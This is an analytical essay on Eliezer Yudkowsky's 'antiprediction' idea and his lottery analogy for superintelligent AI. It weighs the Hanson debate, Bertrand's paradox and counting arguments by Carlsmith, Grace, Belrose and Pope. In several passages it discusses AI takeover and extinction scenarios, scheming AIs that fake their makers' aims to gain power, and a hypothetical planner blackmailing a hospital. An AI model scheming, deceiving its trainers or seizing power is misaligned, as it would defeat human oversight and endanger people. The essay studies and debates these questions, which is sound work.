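# Yudkowsky's antipredictions and the lottery analogy for superintelligent AI

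## The 2008 post and what an antiprediction is

An antiprediction is a forecast that sounds bold but comes from treating many possibilities as about equally likely. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea in a blog post of 9 December 2008, using the example "You won't win the lottery." The speaker sounds certain but has no idea which numbers will come up. Yudkowsky has since used the same lottery to argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all mental abilities, would probably turn out badly, but the 2008 post had a narrower aim.

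*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (Yudkowsky, 2008) appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias near the end of a month-long debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a book that collects the exchange. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself very rapidly from below human ability to far above it. He thought a single AI might do this within weeks. Hanson thought such growth was far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would estimate, and complained that Yudkowsky was reasoning from "unvetted abstractions", general ideas that nobody had tested against data. In the post, Yudkowsky responded with some habits for thinking about the future beyond what the data cover, including antiprediction.

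### Fifty-fifty

Yudkowsky recalls a news story about a new national lottery in Australia. An interviewer asked a man on the street about his odds of winning. The man said, "Fifty-fifty, either I win or I don't."

The man was using the principle of indifference, a respectable rule that gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. His mistake was in how he divided up the possibilities. The outcome space, the full set of possibilities over which someone spreads their uncertainty, is here every combination of balls that the machine might produce. A partition divides that space into cells. The man used two cells, "win" and "not win", and gave each a probability of one half. Yudkowsky uses one cell per combination.

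The post gives no format for the lottery, so take a draw of 6 balls from 45. The number of combinations is

(45 × 44 × 43 × 42 × 41 × 40) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 8,145,060.

Treating all combinations as equally likely gives a ticket a 1 in 8,145,060 chance of winning, while treating the man's two outcomes, "win" and "not win", as equally likely gives it a 1 in 2 chance. The same rule therefore gives answers that differ by a factor of about four million. Yudkowsky argues that "win" and "not win" sound like equally simple descriptions, so people focus on winning and make a tiny region of the space seem larger than it is. He offers to sell tickets to anyone who disagrees. A person who really believed the odds were even should be willing to pay up to half the jackpot for one.

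Yudkowsky describes antipredictions as lying close to a maximum-entropy prior, which is the starting probability distribution that is as spread out as the available knowledge allows. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is calculated by multiplying each possibility's probability p by −log₂ p and adding the results. If all 8,145,060 combinations are equally likely, the entropy is about 23.0 bits, the maximum for this lottery. The man's belief puts half the probability on his own ticket and spreads the other half over the rest, which gives an entropy of about 12.5 bits. "Fifty-fifty" is therefore a strong claim about the draw, even though it sounds noncommittal, and only very good inside information could justify it. "You won't win" has a probability of about 99.99999 percent when all combinations are equally likely. Reaching that figure takes no information about the draw,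 because the statement is true for every combination except the one on the ticket.

The glossary of LessWrong, the community site that later hosted Yudkowsky's posts, defines the term by this closeness to maximum entropy. In its example, someone deeply ignorant of how long a process takes, anywhere from nanoseconds to centuries, spreads probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, on which each multiplication by ten takes up equal room. That person can say the process is very unlikely to take one to three years. A nanosecond to a single century spans about 18.5 powers of ten, and one to three years spans about half a power, so that window gets less than 3 percent of the probability. An older wording of the entry, which Vladimir Nesov created, defined an antiprediction as confidence that an event will not happen. The newer wording is better because a forecast is an antiprediction when it rests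 on a flat distribution, whether or not it is phrased as a denial. The older wording would also cover a reckless denial such as "No card from this deck will be red".

### Aliens with five fingers and a sense of humor

Aliens on television mostly have two arms, two legs, an upright walk and five fingers per hand. Yudkowsky points out that such bodies are a very small part of the space of possible bodies. The prediction that aliens won't look like humans therefore rules out only a small set of possibilities, which seems larger than it is because it is familiar.

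Yudkowsky applies the same argument to minds. "If we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humor" sounds oddly specific to a human listener, as if the speaker had taken an ordinary mind and removed a part. Yudkowsky says he is only predicting that a point in the space of mind designs falls outside "the narrow hyperplane that contains humor". A hyperplane has one dimension fewer than the space around it, like an infinitely thin sheet in a room, so it has no volume. Read literally, the image gives humor a probability of zero, which is lower than the chance of winning any lottery, but it is surely a figure of speech. Anyone can count lottery combinations, whereas no one has listed the possible minds, and Yudkowsky has only an impression that the humorous ones take up little of the space. One commenter similarly objected that drawing a space with "humorous" along one axis does not show which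 of its points correspond to arrangements of atoms that would work, and that it is hard to see how anyone could know a mind is possible without having designed it.

Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the debate, objected to the humor example on different grounds. He argued that traits useful in many circumstances will evolve repeatedly, and that humans probably have a good share of any such traits. His example was rhyme, which makes a poem easier to remember for any creature in whose memory one word primes others that sound like it, even though it looks like a human quirk. Another commenter replied that evolution almost certainly has many other ways to solve the problem humor solves, and that most minds that could plausibly evolve, such as non-social ones, would gain nothing from humor.

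Shulman's method is better, whether or not aliens would have comedy. Aliens would have evolved, and humans are one sample of what evolution produces. One sample is weak evidence, but spreading probability evenly over all conceivable minds ignores it. In practice, the reply to Shulman is a concession on this point, because its arguments are mostly about what evolution would reward.

### Less than a week or more than a century

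Only the timescale example bore directly on the dispute with Hanson. Yudkowsky defends the claim that an AI might go from below human ability to above it in less than a week, which sounds extravagant, by pointing out that a week is 10⁴⁹ Planck intervals. The Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, is roughly the shortest interval at which current physics makes sense. He writes that on an exponential scale from the Planck time to the age of the universe, the timescale on which humans live is no more special than the numbers on a lottery ticket.

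He then restates the point in computer steps. A 2 GHz processor core performs about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week and nearly 10¹⁹ in a century. He argues that any AI that fooms at all is likely to need fewer operations than the core performs in a week or more than it performs in a century, because the range between "isn't all that wide a target".

The relative width of the range from a week to a century depends on the scale. It covers 3.7 of the roughly 61 powers of ten between the Planck time and the age of the universe. The table gives its share under an even spread on that scale and on two others.

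| Even spread over | Under a week | A week to a century | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of ten, from the Planck time to the age of the universe | 80% | 6% | 13% |
| Powers of ten, from one tick of a 2 GHz processor to the age of the universe | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| Seconds, from zero to the age of the universe | almost 0% | almost 0% | 99.999999% |

On the ordinary linear scale, nearly all the probability lies above a century, and the startling forecast becomes "an AI will take millions of years to improve itself". This spread is as even as the other two. Philosophers call this dependence on the choice of scale Bertrand's paradox. Yudkowsky's choice of a logarithmic scale is defensible, because such a scale is often sensible for a quantity whose order of magnitude is unknown, but his result depends on that choice. The result also depends on the lower endpoint. If the range starts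 at the Planck time, more than half the probability goes to an AI that completes its whole ascent within a single tick of its own processor, which is impossible. Excluding that region more than doubles the probability of a human-scale foom.

The even spread also supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky wanted. When LessWrong reran the post in December 2012, a reader observed that the antiprediction here is "less than a week or more than a century". Concluding "less than a week" alone requires further evidence. The post briefly answers that an AI on the slow side of the gap "will be trumped by one of a shorter timescale", meaning that there will be many AIs and the fast ones will overtake the slow ones. This works if their speeds are independent. Suppose each of five designs had a 30 percent chance of needing more than a century. The chance that all five were slow would then be about a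 quarter of one percent. But the designs might be slow for a shared reason, such as improvements to intelligence getting harder to find, and then the chance stays near 30 percent however many designs there are. Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing for a month about whether improvements do get harder to find, and the even spread has no bearing on that question.

The commenter Phil Goetz objected to an earlier step in the reasoning. He and others kept saying that outcomes other than foom were possible, and he thought Yudkowsky kept answering that foom was possible while implying that this made it inevitable. The phrase "any AI that fooms at all" supports his objection as it applies to the timescale argument, since it assumes a foom and concerns only its speed. Goetz had not seen Hanson give foom even a 5 percent chance. Hanson replied that he put the chance below 1 percent for one version,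 in which a single AI suddenly takes over the world and kills or enslaves everyone, but that even 1 percent would be serious.

Goetz also argued elsewhere in the debate that the human timescale is special, because people will do all the early work of improving the AI, possibly for many years, and the AI will then depend for a time on the human economy to make its parts. The speed of AI development is therefore tied to the speed of its developers, at least at the start, whereas a lottery machine has no connection to the numbers on anyone's ticket. This tie is evidence for the narrow window that Yudkowsky treats as an arbitrary target when he spreads probability evenly.

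Hanson was not impressed by the Planck intervals either. In a 10 December post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he wrote that he felt like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He argued that the size of the numbers has nothing to do with how easily anyone will find a long series of powerful improvements to a mind's design.

Yudkowsky put limited weight on the example. He called it "a pretty naive version of the timescale story" in the post, and on 11 December he wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Two years is about 10¹⁷ operations, in the middle of the window that an AI should miss according to the antiprediction. A two-year foom would therefore be evidence against the antiprediction but for Yudkowsky's wider position, so that position must rest on something else.

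### The tools around it

*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* presents antiprediction as one of several checks on a forecast. Yudkowsky says only that he feels "slightly less nervous" about a forecast when several of these checks agree.

One is to prefer disjunctive arguments, which need only one of several routes to hold. Yudkowsky quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes on trial lawyers, who avoid telling a jury that the defendant killed for one of several possible motives, even though a list of alternatives is more probable than a story that needs all its parts to be true. If three independent routes each have a 30 percent chance of holding, the chance that at least one holds is 66 percent, and the chance that all three hold is under 3 percent.

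Another is to work an argument out in detail and then see whether it can still be stated briefly enough to fit on a T-shirt. If it can, it probably does not depend on every detail being right. Yudkowsky gives three slogans for a fast takeoff. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, what happens when computers do the research? Humans resemble chimps closely in brain design but are far more powerful, so power must rise steeply with improvements in design. And humans have only four times a chimp's brain volume, so imagine an AI that suddenly gets a thousand times as much power. He calls these "to some extent disjunctive". The qualification is fair, because two of the three rest on the same comparison with chimps and one mistake about chimps could undermine both. A commenter pointed to a possible mistake, noting that bottlenose dolphins have brains about as large as human ones but show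 no comparable power.

The post ends with three tests of confidence. Yudkowsky asks himself what he thinks he knows and why he thinks he knows it. He asks how worried he is about someday having to write an excuse for being wrong. Finally, he imagines Nature replying "So what?" to his clever analysis, and asks whether he would feel as indignant as if Mars had begun to orbit the Sun in squares or, a little less strongly, as if banks had begun charging negative interest on loans. If he would, he concludes that he must have a very strong argument and looks for it. A commenter linked to a *New York Times* markets report of 10 December 2008 and remarked that negative interest on loans had already happened, at least briefly.

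In the post, Yudkowsky applies antiprediction only to the bodies of aliens, the minds of aliens and the speed of a foom. He does not say that most outcomes of AI are bad. He did believe that a foom would by default produce an "unFriendly" AI, later called an unaligned one, whose goals are not the ones its makers intended or that people would endorse. But when he listed his positions on 11 December, he based this on how the AI would develop, not on a count of good and bad outcomes. Researchers with shallow insight would build the AI, it would change itself haphazardly, its values might drift along the way, and those values would freeze once it was capable enough to modify itself without error.

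In the comments, a reader using the name Unknown predicted that someone would build a superintelligent AI with no attention to Friendliness, that the world would not end, and that it would be interesting to hear Yudkowsky's excuses. Yudkowsky offered to take $10 from Unknown now and pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if all that happened. Unknown posted the money and proposed that the AI need only be clearly more intelligent than any human, and that a week would be long enough for it to end the world. LessWrong's *Bets Registry* lists the wager under "Bets decided eventually". Bryan Caplan, who made a similar bet with Yudkowsky in 2017, explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the optimist has to pay first because the pessimist can enjoy the winnings only before the world ends. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 bet is profitable on average only if the chance of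 Unknown's scenario is below 1 percent.

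## From the lottery to the outcome of superintelligence

Yudkowsky applied the lottery analogy to the value of the future in January 2009, within two months of the 2008 post. In "Value Is Fragile", he argued that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless something with detailed human values shaped it. Replying to a commenter, he compared his task to explaining why a randomly chosen lottery ticket won't win to someone who keeps coming up with new reasons to expect riches. He wrote that the ticket's problem was "big space, small target, poor aim".

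Yudkowsky used the lottery for a narrower purpose in a 2021 written conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, later published the conversation. The two were discussing how far a surprise in AI research should change Yudkowsky's pessimism. Ngo pointed out that deep learning had already produced powerful AI without the self-improvement Yudkowsky wrote about in 2008. Yudkowsky agreed that another revolution might come, but he thought that expecting one particular revolution, with particular miraculous benefits, was like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball is a 37.

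If the first ball in a draw of 6 from 45 is 37, the chance that a ticket with 37 on it will win rises from 1 in 8,145,060 to 1 in 1,086,008, and the chance for any other ticket falls to zero. For someone who hasn't looked at their ticket, the two effects cancel exactly. Similarly, a coming surprise in AI is good news only to someone with a reason to think it will help.

Ngo reasonably answered that he didn't need to know which surprise was coming. If Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster rests on one theory of how capable minds pursue goals, any surprise that makes the theory less relevant should reduce that confidence. This argument works unless the outcome looks bad even without the theory, which Yudkowsky later used the lottery analogy to argue.

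He did so in April 2023, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had asked whether he expected a sudden jump in ability from one of OpenAI's GPT models to the next. Yudkowsky listed several possibilities and said that he didn't know, but that so many people implicitly claimed to know more that his ignorance could sound like a startling prediction. He then said that people put the odds at 50-50 because AI could be good or evil, but that he was uncertain over a wider space of outcomes, in which good is "a fairly narrow range". The future might be paperclips, staples or tiny spirals. He called such forecasts "anti-predictions", and a few minutes later he compared the people who say 50-50 to someone who expects to win the lottery half the time.

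MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) repeats the comparison, but only in the fourth of its five parts, on why a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. MIRI argues in the third part that a superintelligence probably would have the wrong goals, because developers grow AIs through training instead of designing them, training shapes behavior without reliably instilling a chosen goal, and the companies are not taking the problem seriously. MIRI then uses the lottery to answer a reader who accepts all this but thinks that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones because nobody can foresee the specifics. It argues that most of the tickets humanity could draw are losing ones. A reader who rejects the third part has no reason to accept the analogy, since a developer who can choose an AI's goals is not leaving them to chance.

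The lottery also appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. *Resources for Introduction* gives the title of the book's introduction as "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, by Quirk, quotes the passage, which pairs the lottery with an ice cube in hot water. Nobody can say where each molecule will be in ten minutes, but the ice will certainly melt. Yudkowsky and Soares use the examples to show that some forecasts can be easy even when their details are impossible to predict, and they don't mention the man who thought his chances were even. Quirk liked the passage but complained that the physics example hints that the forecast is as certain as a natural law. The complaint is fair, because the ice cube shows that "easy calls" exist, but it takes a separate argument to show that human extinction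 is one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares also recall an easy call that failed. Anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović would die in a 1972 plane crash, but she survived.

### The argument in steps

The phrase "big space, small target, poor aim" nearly states the argument already. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Nobody knows which of a very wide range of goals a superintelligence would have, or what it would turn the world into.
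2. Outcomes that are good for people fill a small part of that range.
3. Nothing favors the good part by much.
4. So a bad outcome is very likely.

The smaller the share of possible outcomes that are good, the more strongly whatever determines the outcome must favor them to make a good outcome likely. If good outcomes make up a share *g* of the possibilities, and each good possibility is *w* times as likely as each bad one, the chance of a good outcome is *wg* / (*wg* + 1 − *g*).

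| Share of the range that is good | No favoring | Favored 10 times | Favored 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 53% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Yudkowsky reasons as if the bottom row were the right one. When Patel suggested that training on human text must at least improve the odds, Yudkowsky conceded that it might make a good result ten times more likely, but described the change as "0% instead of 0%". That answer is correct if the good share is tiny, but badly wrong if it is one in ten.

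MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively. Taken literally, the lottery analogy implies far longer odds against a good outcome than that estimate requires. If one in ten possible outcomes were good and all were equally likely, the chance of a bad outcome would already be 90 percent. If good outcomes were as rare as winning tickets in the draw of 6 numbers from 45, each would have to be about 900,000 times as likely as each bad one to bring the chance of a bad outcome down to 90 percent. The comparison is rough, because MIRI's figure presumably also covers the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence.

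### Rejecting 50 percent and arriving at 99

Yudkowsky's reply to "good or evil, so 50-50" is valid however large the good region is, because two labels need not be equally likely. But it only removes a bad reason for saying 50 percent, without establishing a different probability. It applies equally to a pessimist who says "either AI kills us or it doesn't, so the risk is 50 percent".

The analogy also doesn't apply to people who reach a middling probability by weighing evidence. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, as putting the existential threat above 50 percent. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, put the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe between 10 and 90 percent. Nothing suggests that either of them reached their figures by counting "good" and "bad" as two tickets. Patel wasn't doing so either. At the end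 of the interview, he listed reasons to doubt that doom was more than 50 percent likely, and he thought any one of them, if true, would make it much less likely.

The argument gets from "not 50 percent" to near-certainty of a bad outcome only if good outcomes are rare and nothing much favors them. For some decisions the difference hardly matters. Quirk is not persuaded that a superintelligence would certainly destroy humanity, but thinks a 10 percent chance is reason enough not to build one.

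The word "unaligned" can make near-certainty about the outcome look easier to reach than it is. MIRI describes alignment as the problem of robustly directing superintelligent AIs at intended objectives. In a large enough space of goals, nearly every goal differs from the intended one, so "most possible superintelligences are unaligned" is close to true by definition. It doesn't follow that most of them would kill anyone. An AI that cared about people but gave freedom slightly less weight than its makers wanted would also be unaligned. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the safe drives as a "vanishingly narrow set", but it counts a drive as safe only if it fits human flourishing in all circumstances, a test few human beings would pass.

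MIRI has an argument that an unaligned superintelligence would be lethal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, and people need air, water, food and sunlight that an AI could put to other uses. People could also build a rival superintelligence, which gives the first one a reason to get rid of them. Even an AI that people couldn't threaten might make the Earth uninhabitable with waste heat from its machinery. If this is right, goals with nothing else in common lead to the same disaster, so we can know that most goals are bad without counting them. The argument is persuasive for an AI that is indifferent to people, but much weaker for one that cares about them imperfectly.

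### How small is the target?

In "Value Is Fragile," Yudkowsky argued that caring imperfectly would not be enough, because human value has several parts and losing just one of them can ruin everything. Without boredom, the best possible future might be a single excellent experience repeated forever. The future might also be full of activity with nobody there to enjoy it if the value placed on consciousness were lost.

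Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that these examples involve the wrong kind of error. Yudkowsky removes a whole component of human values, whereas an AI that learns values from a great deal of data would more plausibly get each component slightly wrong. Grace compares this with drawing faces. A child drawing from memory may well forget the nose, and the result is no longer a normal face, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave it out. Forgetting boredom is likewise the mistake of a person writing out human values from memory, which she suspects was closer to the plan in 2009.

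Grace also questions whether the target is a single point. People would probably disagree somewhat about values even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went, so human values cover a region. An AI whose values fell inside it would be no worse, on average, than handing the future to some other human being. Around it lies a larger region of values that are not human but that incentives can keep in line, as they do with most bad people, though Grace expects this region to shrink as the AI gets more capable. The question is then how close an AI's values need to be to human ones, and she says nobody knows. She allows that an AI could end up arbitrarily far away if it learned to fake the goals its trainers want while having quite different ones.

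The face comparison leaves out the effect of optimization. An image generator produces typical faces. A program that searches all possible images for the one its learned standard rates most face-like may well choose something no person would recognize as a face, because a hard enough search finds the places where the standard is wrong. Similarly, a small error in an AI's values could be harmless in everyday conduct but ruinous once a superintelligence rearranges the world to score as highly as possible by those values.

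So the size of the target depends on both what goals the AI has and how hard it pursues them. Grace doubts that it must pursue them so hard. She describes systems that tend to bring about a result but don't take every opportunity to, such as an AI that works to make Walmart profitable but would never build nanotechnology to manipulate shoppers' brains. MIRI expects AI to be as relentless as Stockfish, a chess program that never eases off, because it thinks long and difficult tasks require this. Someone who agrees with MIRI should think the target is small even for an AI that learned human values quite well, while someone who agrees with Grace can accept that Yudkowsky's examples are disasters and still think the target is fairly large.

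In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers Grace's points, or that the points no longer apply under a slightly different argument for AI risk. They also think current alignment techniques are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. This claim concerns our ability to steer AI toward a good outcome, so it could be true even if the range of good outcomes were as wide as Grace thinks.

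In the interview, Yudkowsky gave a shorter argument that good outcomes are improbable. Patel suggested that an AI built to predict human text might keep people around as a source of data. Yudkowsky answered that with no people left there would be nothing to predict, and that any motive contrived to keep humans happy loses nearly all its probability once its description runs past about five words. But extra detail makes every scenario less likely, including bad ones such as a future of paperclips, which is also very specific. In a lottery, each losing combination is exactly as improbable as the winning one, and a ticket probably loses only because there are so many losing combinations. Yudkowsky needs the bad scenarios to be more probable in total than the good ones, and the improbability of Patel's one example does little to show that they are.

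### Patel's two objections

Patel accepted that saying "I don't know" more honestly than other people deserves credit, but only for being calm and measured. He argued that to forecast the death of humanity, Yudkowsky needed to show that his theory had real predictive power. Patel found it unsatisfying that the theory made no other predictions about the years before the end, yet made the most remarkable prediction in the world.

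Yudkowsky asked which other theory had better predicted the previous three years of AI. He also said that an end state can be easier to predict than the path to it. Someone playing Go against AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players, can predict that AlphaGo will win without predicting a single move. He added that forecasting the future is "not quite like that".

People can predict AlphaGo's victory because they know what it is trying to do and have watched it succeed. The comparison supports the forecast that a superintelligence would get what it wants, but it gives no information about whether people could live with what it wants, which is the part Patel doubted. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had little to go on there. He said an alien who had watched 10,000 planets build AI would know roughly where such projects end up, while people on Earth are "guessing much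 more blindly". Unlike lottery players, who stay ignorant because the machine is designed to keep the draw unpredictable, people can learn how trained AI systems turn out. A forecast that rests on ignorance about AI should therefore change readily as they learn.

Patel's other objection was that things stay as they are unless there is very good reason to expect otherwise. Yudkowsky replied that what people call normal has existed only briefly in a universe 13.8 billion years old, on part of the surface of one planet, and has changed enormously in the last 20,000 years alone. Patel said this argument proved too much, since a preacher could defend the rapture in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that the rapture violates the laws of physics. Patel then imagined someone arguing that self-copying nanomachines would soon turn the whole world into goo, and Yudkowsky remarked that life had already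 done something like this.

The age of the universe gives little support to Yudkowsky's argument. Twenty thousand years is about 1.4 millionths of cosmic history, so a moment picked at random would almost certainly contain no civilization. But the question is what follows the present moment, and the present state of the world is good evidence about the near future however old the universe is. Hanson made much the same objection about Planck intervals in 2008.

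Yudkowsky's argument was stronger when he gave a cause for the break with the past. He said that the first molecule that copied itself began a world of living things, and that the first intelligence able to design other intelligences would begin a change just as deep. This is a good reason to doubt that the future will look like the present, but Patel did not expect it to. He expected any given vision of the future to be wrong, and objected that one kind of strangeness in the past does not support predicting an entirely different kind in the future.

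## Which possibilities should count as equally likely

The third step of the argument is that nothing makes good outcomes much more likely than others. People can check the matching claim about a lottery, because the operators use balls of the same size and weight and the machine mixes them so thoroughly that no combination comes up more often than another. Players who call every combination equally likely are therefore relying on knowledge of the machine. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the process that would give a superintelligence its goals.

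Without that knowledge, the forecast depends on the choice of a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each region of an outcome space. Yudkowsky's timescale forecast depended on such a choice, and so do forecasts about something as simple as a straight line across a circle.

### Three ways to draw a chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the same circle.

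Suppose the person picks two points on the circle at random and joins them. If the triangle has one corner at the first point, its other two corners mark off the opposite third of the circumference. The chord is longer than a side only if the second point lands in that third, so the probability is 1/3.

The person could instead pick the chord's distance from the center, with every distance up to the radius equally likely. Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the center, and longer chords are closer to it, so the answer is 1/2. Or the person could pick the chord's midpoint, with every point inside the circle equally likely. The midpoints of these longer chords fill an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

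The man who thought he had a fifty-fifty chance of winning the lottery could have corrected himself by dividing "not win" into separate combinations. Dividing the possibilities more finely doesn't help with the chords, because all three methods already treat each chord as a separate possibility.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought the puzzle still had one right answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he imagined a person tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or exact position, so Jaynes reasoned that if the question has a definite answer, it cannot depend on either. The same tosses should therefore produce the same pattern of chords in a smaller circle drawn inside the original, or in another circle slightly to one side.

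| Spread evenly | Chance of a long chord | Same pattern on a smaller circle? | Same pattern on a shifted circle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints, around the circumference | 1/3 | No | No |
| Distance from the center | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Midpoint, over the area | 1/4 | Yes | No |

Only 1/2 passes both tests. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. The lengths of the 128 resulting chords closely matched the prediction.

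Jaynes concluded that people should apply indifference to whole problems instead of single events. Two problems that look the same, given what is known, should get the same answer. A question about a poker hand doesn't specify the order of the cards before the shuffle, so the answer must be the same for every starting order, which makes all deals equally likely. A lottery works the same way, since swapping the numbers on two balls leaves the problem unchanged.

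Jaynes wrote that his prediction held because a person tossing straws lacks the skill to produce a different pattern of chords, not because ignorance controls where straws fall. A precise enough machine, he wrote, could produce any pattern. Alon Drory (2015) doubts that symmetry settles even this puzzle, because Jaynes assumed a particular way of throwing. According to R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes’ principle of transformation groups* (2015), Drory's alternative is to stick the straws on darts and throw the darts. If the darts land evenly over the circle and the straws point in random directions, about 61 percent of the chords are long, which is a fourth answer. Jaynes could reply that hitting the circle every time takes skill, but then the answer depends on how skilled the thrower is.

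Jaynes also admitted that he could not solve every such problem. Suppose a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine. How likely is it to be at least three-quarters wine? Spreading probability evenly over the share of wine gives 1/2, while spreading it evenly over the ratio of water to wine gives 1/3. Jaynes suspected that the question leaves so much open that no answer could be consistent with all its symmetries.

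### Do AI goals have a symmetry?

The lottery argument needs an equivalent of swapping the balls. "People flourish" and "the Earth becomes paperclips" would deserve equal probability if exchanging them didn't change the problem of forecasting what a superintelligence will want. But it does change the problem, because developers are trying to build an AI that wants people to flourish, none of them wants one that makes only paperclips, and current systems learn from text by people who share that preference. These facts surely belong in the statement of the problem, which Jaynes required to include every circumstance that common sense suggests could affect the result.

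A pessimist can answer that developers have so little control over an AI's goals that their intentions hardly matter. That would restore something like the symmetry, since the pattern in which Jaynes's straws fall also depends on nobody being able to aim them well enough to change it. But this is a claim about what developers can do, so ignorance doesn't support it.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (February 2024), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the principle of indifference altogether. They criticize what they call counting arguments, which infer from "there are many more Xs than Ys" that "we will probably get an X". Their target is the researcher Joe Carlsmith's argument that training should, other things equal, produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to share its makers' aims while planning to gain power. Carlsmith's reason is that many goals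 could motivate a schemer, whereas an AI that performs well without scheming needs fairly specific ones. Belrose and Pope reply that similar reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks memorize their training examples and learn nothing more general.

Belrose and Pope criticize the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favor any of them. They argue that coins and dice obey it only because people make them that way. Even a die violates it if we count orientations instead of faces. If all orientations were equally likely, a tumbling die would often come to rest on a corner, but it almost never does. They add that every event becomes fifty-fifty if the only two possibilities are that it happens or that it doesn't. Yudkowsky blamed that mistake on how one man divided the possibilities, but Belrose and Pope take it as a reason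 to distrust the whole method.

Jaynes's physics examples suggest that they go too far. Nobody designed gas molecules to be fair, yet in the nineteenth century James Clerk Maxwell correctly predicted the viscosity of gases by deciding which molecular arrangements to treat as equally possible. The melting of the ice cube in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is easy to predict for similar reasons. Experiments confirmed Maxwell's choice, but nobody has a comparable test for the goals of superintelligences.

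Rejecting indifference removes an argument for scheming but doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Belrose and Pope put the chance that it emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, and they need evidence about how networks learn to support an estimate that low.

### Goals as basic parts of a mind

The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope quote, accepts a restricted version of the principle of indifference. If one variable explains another, he would spread probability evenly only over the explanatory variable, or over something more basic still. For example, the way a die is thrown explains which face lands on top, so if probability should be spread evenly at all, it should be over the possible throws rather than over the faces.

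This restriction might rescue the lottery argument. Carlsmith describes a picture in which a mind has a "goal slot", separate from the machinery that pursues whatever goal the slot contains. On that picture the goal explains the behavior, so Huemer could allow an even spread over goals but not over behaviors. That would block the argument that networks should only memorize, but not the argument for scheming.

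Belrose and Pope answer that an AI's goals are only a summary, sometimes convenient, of the many habits it learns for different contexts. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many operating plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to cause a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans, the system might tell staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They argue that it would not blackmail the hospital into canceling surgery, because the rating program learned from ordinary medical plans and would give blackmail no special score. This is convincing for such a simple planner, but a more capable system might work out for itself which actions prevent lawsuits.

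The dispute matters less for the lottery argument than it seems. Even if an AI has a goal slot, training fills it, so training explains the goal. Under Huemer's rule, we should then assign equal probabilities one step further back, to the possibilities for whatever explains the result of training. There is a real lottery at that level, because programmers usually set a network's initial numbers with a random number generator whose probabilities they know. But nearly all of those draws might lead to good goals, or almost none, and we can't find out which by counting the possible goals.

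### A counting argument about counting arguments

In a LessWrong discussion in May 2026, a critic argued that the choice of measure would not matter if every reasonable measure made good goals rare. The critic was responding to a post that used Bertrand's paradox against counting arguments. The poster had compared measures to map projections, which can distort relative size, as when a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. The critic replied that there are many ways to measure the space of possible minds, and that minds that value human happiness take up much room in almost none of them. The poster called this "just a counting argument about counting arguments". Claiming that almost all measures agree requires deciding how to count the measures.

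The critic's claim is still plausible. The critic imagined every possible setting of the numbers in an enormous neural network. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, but only a tiny fraction of those would produce a friendly one. A measure that made friendliness common would need a lot of specific information built into it.

The poster answered with an example from biology. Of all possible genomes for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, because most would produce blobs of brain. Yet most animals that intelligent do have legs, because evolution does not pick genomes evenly. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges draws a similar parallel with creationists, who calculate that working proteins are too rare to arise at random. These replies show that a selective process can make a rare feature common, but they give no reason to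 think that AI training selects for friendliness. The poster acknowledged that nobody really knows how hard it would be to create a process that does.

The critic gives some numbers purely as an illustration, starting with a chance of 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ that a random superintelligent network is friendly. The chance rises to about 20 percent for a network trained first on a large body of data, and to perhaps 50 percent after further training. If training can change the odds that much, we can infer almost nothing about the final odds from the initial rarity of friendly networks.

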